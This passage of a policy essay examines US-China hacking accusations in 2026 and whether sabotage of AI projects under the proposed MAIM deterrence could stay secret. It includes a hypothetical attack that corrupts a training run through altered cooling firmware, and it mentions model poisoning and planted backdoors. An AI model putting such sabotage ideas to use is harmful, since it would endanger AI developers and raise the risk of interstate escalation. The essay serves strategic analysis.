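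Lin did not announce a new case against the NSA, threaten retaliation or break off any talks. The Global Times went further. In Feng's article, an unnamed expert said that a group called NightEagle, operating from the United States, had been stealing information from Chinese semiconductor, quantum technology and AI companies. The expert said the group's main aim was espionage and offered no evidence that readers could check. Leaving new claims to experts in the state press lets China answer an accusation without the Foreign Ministry having to defend the details.

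### A new channel and another accusation

On 25 September 2026, after the summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

A channel for AI incidents could help if an AI system broke into foreign computers without orders and the victim mistook this for a state attack, because the government responsible could explain privately what had happened. It is less clear that either side would use the channel to discuss hacking it had ordered, because that would require the kind of admission that Wang Lei only hinted at in Geneva. The next exchange was due by November, but it remains unclear whether the November meetings dealt with state hacking or sabotage.

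Accusations continued despite the new dialogue. On 8 October, less than two weeks after the AI channel was announced, the Justice Department made public another seizure, which a federal judge in Pennsylvania had approved on 6 October. The government took seven domains that it said hackers at Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing security company, had used to run two tools. Microscan looked for weaknesses in networks, and FishHub sent deceptive emails that could give the hackers control of a victim's computer.

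The scanned networks included a South Carolina power company, airports in Japan and Poland, and Taiwanese gas and electricity companies, according to ANI's *US disrupts Chinese-linked hacking network, seizes 7 domains*. The court filings did not establish that the hackers had broken into any of these. The confirmed victims were mostly Taiwanese universities, about 20 of them through FishHub. As with QTFY, the long list of infrastructure targets sounds more alarming than the confirmed break-ins, and any judgement about sabotage must distinguish scanning a power company from entering its network.

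This case also shows how little the accusations and penalties had disrupted Integrity Tech. In September 2024, the FBI dismantled a network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices linked to the company. The Treasury imposed sanctions on it in January 2025, and Britain imposed its own that December. Some of the company's tools remained accessible, according to the FBI's affidavit. The hackers may recover again, since seizing a domain does not necessarily disable the servers behind it, according to CircleID's *US Seizes Seven Domains Linked to Alleged Chinese Cyber Espionage Operation*.

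The Justice Department did not announce charges against the company or any individual. China's response was also mild. Mao Ning accused Washington of double standards and spreading misinformation, but said China wanted to tackle internet risks jointly with the United States (Cybernews' *US targets alleged China-linked hacking network with domain seizures*). In 2014, Beijing had suspended the two countries' cyber working group in response to the indictment of its officers. By 2026, both governments seemed to believe their talks could continue despite an accusation against a contractor.

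The accusations of August and October were therefore close to routine, but officials still chose when to publish them, which instruments to use and what penalties to add. Negotiation seems to have affected the penalties more than the publicity. This is good evidence that a government may respond to espionage with an accusation but no retaliation. It is much weaker evidence that Washington would keep quiet about a Chinese operation to protect a deal, because in both cases it chose to speak.

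### The outages of November 2026

A cover story for sabotage would work only if the public believed it. In November 2026, American officials had to explain a series of failures that, on all the available evidence, had nothing to do with sabotage.

On Friday 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration stopped all flights in the United States for several hours, the longest such stop since the September 2001 attacks. Officials said work to replace old copper wire with fibre-optic cable at a facility in Arkansas had flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system. On Monday a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online transactions at several banks, and a technical problem at United Airlines delayed flights. On Tuesday Apple's services failed after an internal update, Marriott's customers had trouble signing in, and one of the NSA's classified networks slowed during scheduled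 maintenance. A Microsoft outage also affected email that week. The causes given here come from ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026).

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that the outages were separate failures linked to maintenance and technical changes, and "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of hostile action. Clayton also mentioned a growing threat from Iran but did not connect it to the outages.

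The official account is convincing. Several of the companies gave their own explanations, and United and Marriott both said their problems were unrelated to cybersecurity. Large computer systems often fail when engineers change them, and a cluster of failures in one week can happen by chance. To hide an attack, the government would have needed cooperation from several companies with different customers and lawyers, and from the engineers who repaired the systems.

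Public fears of a cyberattack had grown, and some of Trump's allies in Congress still demanded more answers about what had gone wrong, according to The Straits Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026). Democrats criticised the administration's handling of the flight stop. Much of the criticism was about competence and did not allege a cover-up. Clayton accepted that the timing raised fair questions. Trump had described the situation simply as "fine", and the administration had made its task harder by struggling to give a consistent message.

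A government concealing real sabotage would probably say much the same as Clayton did, so the public cannot judge such a statement by its wording. It has to check whether the companies' accounts agree and whether the technical explanation makes sense. In November both supported the government, and officials still had to defend their account before Congress. A false account of a blackout or a damaged data centre would face the same questions, and engineers, companies and journalists could find its inconsistencies.

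## Since 2025: whether sabotage of AI programs could stay an open secret

Sabotage of an AI project may be easier to keep secret than sabotage of a power grid, because the work happens inside data centres and outsiders usually see only the finished model. An AI company can hide the loss of three weeks of work on a new model much more easily than an airline can hide cancelled flights. Some strategists expect the United States and China to threaten each other with this kind of sabotage.

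### How MAIM is meant to work

In March 2025 *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. They argue that a state with sole control of it could develop new weapons so quickly that it might dominate every rival, even a nuclear-armed one, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

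In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike the AI project first, rather than to strike back after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Most discussions assume that the United States is ahead and that China would do the sabotage, but the same logic applies if China takes the lead.

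The attacks could start small and become more severe if the project continued. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation from cyberattacks and poisoning models (corrupting what they learn) to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It suggests that such threats may be the default if states do not agree on something better.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat should deter because AI projects are easy to disrupt. The largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A government that tried to protect all of this would have less time and money for research. If it expected its rivals to wreck the project anyway, it would have less reason to race.

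For this to work, a rival has to know that others can observe and disrupt its projects, and have a rough idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of such a provocation is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. But they say that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if no one can identify the saboteur.

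That would suit open secrets, since a state could sabotage its rival, never admit it, and still discourage the rival from racing. However, Hendrycks and Khoja also want mild early attacks to work as messages that a rival has crossed a line, in case other communication fails. Engineers who mistake sabotage for a bad batch of chips will replace the chips and carry on. If they recognise the sabotage but do not know what provoked it, they will probably just improve their security. To make a rival slow down, the attacker has to let the rival's leaders know what would make the attacks stop. MAIM therefore probably needs some private acknowledgement, though it may not need public attribution.

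### Whether a rival can see the danger coming

Critics doubted that either government could tell when to attack. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, argued this in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr returned to the argument in 2026, writing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there was no obvious point at which to strike. He and his colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

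David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, explained the problem in more detail in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). AI systems help researchers a little more with each new version, so a country can approach full automation in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign spy would know even less. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggested that the threat of sabotage could force a rival to accept inspections. Abecassis replied that this was circular, because the attacker would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

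Projects may also become harder to find. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that developers might spread the work over many sites or move it underground. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's supporters underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to act. They also say that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. The generals have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, but nobody has yet taken down the American power grid.

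The power grid is weak evidence, because an adversary might have left it alone for other reasons. If the American agencies are right about Volt Typhoon, this ambiguity did not stop China from preparing an attack, though it may have helped stop China from carrying one out. Hendrycks and Khoja's better answer is that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a reason to worry about the race, but it does not make MAIM's threats easier to time.

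### Whether the victim can tell who did it

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because a country under attack knows who launched the missiles. They expect AI to make cyberattacks harder to attribute, since it could imitate another country's coding style and methods. In some cases, the attackers might be AI systems with no clear operator. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM should not be judged by the standards of retaliation. Under MAIM, a state attacks in response to a dangerous project, not an earlier attack, so it needs to identify only the project.

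The reply is fair about the attacker, but the victim still has to decide what to do and could easily blame the wrong country. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot compete in AI by other means. The American government might then mistakenly retaliate against China for a Russian operation.

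Better deniability also does not necessarily make an open secret more durable. If nobody can tell who was responsible, the operation is just a secret, and the two governments have no shared understanding to keep them from escalating. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how a government whose systems a rival has secretly compromised could enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it is, so that both sides go to war expecting to win. An attacker might therefore do better to let the victim find out about the compromise.

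### Whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it

Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and save copies along the way. Abecassis therefore expects that if somebody corrupted a team's work, the team could return to an earlier copy and lose only time. Malware that destroys hardware would have difficulty reaching enough machines before somebody cut the power. Even Stuxnet, he writes, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

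A state that thinks superintelligence will decide its future may accept such delays and keep going. The attacker would then have to threaten wider punishment, perhaps against targets unrelated to AI, which Abecassis considers much more dangerous. Rehman and his colleagues add that if a state gives in to MAIM, it loses its AI project, which is about what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails.

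Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. It makes a race more expensive, and attacks on the riskiest research may push the rival towards safer methods. A rival that keeps going despite the sabotage also reveals how determined it is. These benefits are real, but much more modest than preventing superintelligence.

Escalation is the more serious problem. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, an official policy statement, left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war. The United States could also threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, though Wildeford and Delaney call this risky.

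Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attacks, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three steps hold. These are personal judgements, but they show that someone can think each step more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

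Sabotage that only causes delays is bad for MAIM but fairly good for open secrets, because a government can absorb a small loss without telling anyone. Abecassis observed something like this in two tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both sides kept making progress, but more slowly, a result he called stable. He acknowledged that the sample was small. Players also do not face real voters, journalists or losses.

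### What better security would do

Much of the work published in 2026 recommends making AI projects harder to sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden its own. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a desperate attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

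Better security could make secret sabotage less tempting by making it less effective. But a government that still felt it had to stop a rival would have only visible methods left, such as a missile strike on a data centre, which few governments could leave unanswered. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

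Delaney lists policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race, such as keeping security below the highest level so that cyberattacks still work, and building data centres in remote places where sabotage would kill fewer people. An American or Chinese leader seems unlikely to openly choose to leave a strategic industry vulnerable. Room for secret sabotage is therefore more likely to come from poor security than from deliberate policy, and it may shrink as security improves.

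### AI in the public accusations

Public accusations of hacking already extend to AI. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state, had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic could see the hackers' instructions to Claude on its own systems, so it could work out what had happened and make the accusation without a government's help.

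A year later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre went further and accused China over what it might do in the future. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the centre said in a report published on 3 November 2026 that China, Russia and other states were "highly likely" to use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028. It also judged that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against critical infrastructure and was the country best placed to do so.

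Mao Ning of China's Foreign Ministry replied the next day that Britain was using "speculative language to smear China in the absence of evidence". Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026) reports that she called the hacking claims a pretext to curb China's AI development and asked for new rules on AI and cybersecurity at the United Nations. Her complaint about speculation was partly fair, since nobody can produce forensic evidence of an attack that has not happened. But the centre also made a claim about China's present intent, which Mao did not specifically deny. Xinhua's summary of the forecast left out Russia and the other states, which made the report look more like an attack on China alone.

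Both accusations concern the use of AI for hacking, not sabotage of AI projects. The closest Chinese claim, made in the state press, is that NightEagle stole information from Chinese AI companies, which would also be espionage. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggested that stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is a kind of sabotage because it narrows the leader's advantage. By that definition AI sabotage may already be common, but the definition is too broad to be useful here because the victim still has its model.

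The United States and China have publicly accused each other mainly of espionage and pre-positioning. Some accusations go further. The Harbin police said that the NSA tried to disrupt the Asian Winter Games, and Lin Jian has complained of American attacks on Chinese infrastructure. But investigators did not show in any of the major public cases from 2014 to 2026 that either state had destroyed or disabled the other's systems. Whether the two governments would show restraint after destructive sabotage is therefore largely untested.

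Abecassis asked in 2025 why nobody had yet seen sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Perhaps neither the US nor China feels threatened enough to attempt it. Mazarr sees no sign that either government expects a sudden strategic defeat, and Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. It may also be that sabotage has happened and everyone involved has kept quiet. The first explanation is simpler, but the public record would look the same if the second were true.

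### Why somebody would probably talk

Even if both governments wanted to hide an act of sabotage, others could reveal it. American prosecutors and security companies already publicize hacking for their own reasons. An AI company might disclose sabotage to warn others, ask for government help or explain to investors why its model is late. It might also stay quiet to avoid looking careless, and a company that reports the misuse of its product may be less willing to report that somebody has damaged it.

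Any one of these independent voices can end mutual silence. They matter much less to accusation without retaliation, though a company may publish when leaders are under pressure not to look weak.

The two governments also have their own reasons to accuse each other. China blamed the NSA for a cyberattack on the National Time Service Center without any visible outside pressure. An attack on a Chinese AI company would give Beijing another reason, since it would support the claim that the United States wants to hold back Chinese technology. A government that gains from publicity is unlikely to stay silent for long, although it can gain just as much by accusing without retaliating.

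Public promises to punish sabotage, by contrast, would make it harder to accuse without retaliating, and might even encourage silence. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals or sabotages its AI. After such a promise, an American president who accused China and then did nothing would look weak, and so would have a reason either to retaliate or to say nothing. The agenda partly avoids this problem by proposing to classify the detailed plan and make the public version deliberately less specific, which would leave a president more choice.

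### What could keep sabotage contained

Both countries accuse selectively, however. The United States never charged anyone over the theft of its personnel records, and the FBI and Pangu Lab each kept findings about state hackers to themselves for years. These cases are only weak evidence that both countries would stay quiet about sabotage, because most of the secrets eventually came out and all of them concerned espionage. There is better evidence that a country might accuse without retaliating, since the United States has twice reportedly held back sanctions for the sake of trade while still accusing China in public.

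States may tolerate cyberattacks on AI projects in the same way. Delaney points out that states already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, while a missile strike on another country's civilian AI project would be far outside the accepted rules. A state might therefore respond to sabotage by malware more as it responds to espionage than as it would to a missile strike. This depends on the damage, because a fire that killed technicians would look much less like other hacking than corrupted files do.

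A denial can also help prevent retaliation. If China denied sabotaging an American project, the president could demand proof or order an investigation before deciding how to respond. This helps only the looser form, since mutual silence involves no accusation to deny. Under MAIM, however, the attacker wants the victim's leaders to disbelieve the denial, because otherwise they will not connect the sabotage with their own AI policy. The public denial has to be firm enough to give both governments an excuse for restraint, while the victim's leaders privately remain sure who was responsible.

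Private channels could provide that certainty. Delaney mentions that China might insert a hidden backdoor into an American model, or just claim to have done so, and that either could stop the American armed forces from trusting the model. China could make such a claim only in private. The claim might be a bluff, but the Americans would still have to spend time checking it. A private message like this could support mutual silence by ensuring that both sides know. It could also support the looser form, since a government could privately tell its rival that it planned to accuse but not to retaliate.

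But private messages can leak, as Wang Lei's reported remarks in Geneva did, and an admission of sabotage would be a much bigger story than his hint. A government could also use the new AI incident channel to ask about a suspicious failure, but its rival could deny knowing anything about it.

### A training run that loses three weeks

Suppose a Chinese company is training a large model, which takes several months and thousands of chips. Chips begin to fail more often than usual. Then the model's performance suddenly drops, and the engineers find errors in the saved copies they would normally return to. They go back to an older copy and repeat three weeks of work.

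At first they have no reason to suspect an attack, since large computer systems often fail without one. Then someone finds that a software update for the cooling equipment differs slightly from the supplier's version. The altered update let some of the chips overheat. The MSS investigates and finds similarities to leaked NSA tools. Its investigators now think the United States was probably responsible, but they do not know whether the Americans are aware of the discovery.

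If China says nothing, it avoids telling the Americans how much damage they did or how the engineers found the cause. It can quietly warn its other AI companies, and its leaders face no public demand for revenge. But the Americans may think that the attack went unnoticed, or that China will put up with it, and try again. This is also not yet mutual silence, because the Americans do not know that China knows.

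A private protest would solve that problem. A Chinese diplomat could describe the altered update and warn that another attack would have consequences. If the United States wanted China to stop a particular kind of research, it could hint at that in its reply. But the protest would reveal part of what the MSS had learned, and the Americans would probably neither confirm nor deny anything. If the update turned out to be a supplier's mistake, China would have shown its rival a weakness for nothing.

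China's record suggests it might eventually accuse the United States publicly. That would embarrass the United States and might win sympathy from countries that want to build their own AI. It would also reveal that a leading Chinese project was vulnerable, and some people in China would ask why the government had not struck back. If the sabotage had delayed the project by three weeks and injured no one, leaders could probably respond by condemning it and publishing a list of NSA tools. This would be much harder if they believed the delay had lost China the lead in a race that both governments thought would decide the balance of power.

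Whether China could choose to keep the sabotage quiet depends partly on how many others know. Suppose there are five parties: the company, the MSS, the equipment supplier, a Chinese security company that helped to investigate, and the American agency that carried out the attack. If each independently has a 20% chance of disclosing the sabotage within a year, the chance that none of them discloses it is 0.8^5, or about 33%. With ten parties, or with the same five over two years, the chance falls to about 11%.

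These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such parties talk. The table shows how much the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that nobody discloses within a year |
|---|---|
| Five parties, each with an independent 20% chance of disclosing | 33% |
| Ten parties, each with an independent 20% chance | 11% |
| Five parties, but strict state secrecy lowers each chance to 5% | 77% |
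| Five parties, but the security company has a 60% chance | 16% |
| Five parties, but the four Chinese ones follow a single decision with a 20% chance of disclosure | 64% |
| Five parties that all follow a single decision with a 20% chance of disclosure | 80% |

State secrecy makes each party less likely to talk. It also ties their choices together, so the company, the supplier and the security company are likely to stay quiet as long as the MSS does. But the ministry could also use that control to end the silence whenever it wanted. A diplomatic crisis could also raise every party's chance of talking. If each chance rose to 40% a year, five independent parties would keep the secret for a year only about 8% of the time.

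If the victim were an American company, the government would have less control over what became public. Employees could speak to reporters, investors could ask about the delay, and prosecutors could open a case. An American security company might find the same altered update on another customer's network and publish it without knowing that two governments were trying to keep it quiet. Mutual silence would therefore be less likely to last after Chinese sabotage of an American project than after American sabotage of a Chinese one. The White House would still have considerable control over sanctions and military retaliation, so the looser form of open secret might survive the publicity.
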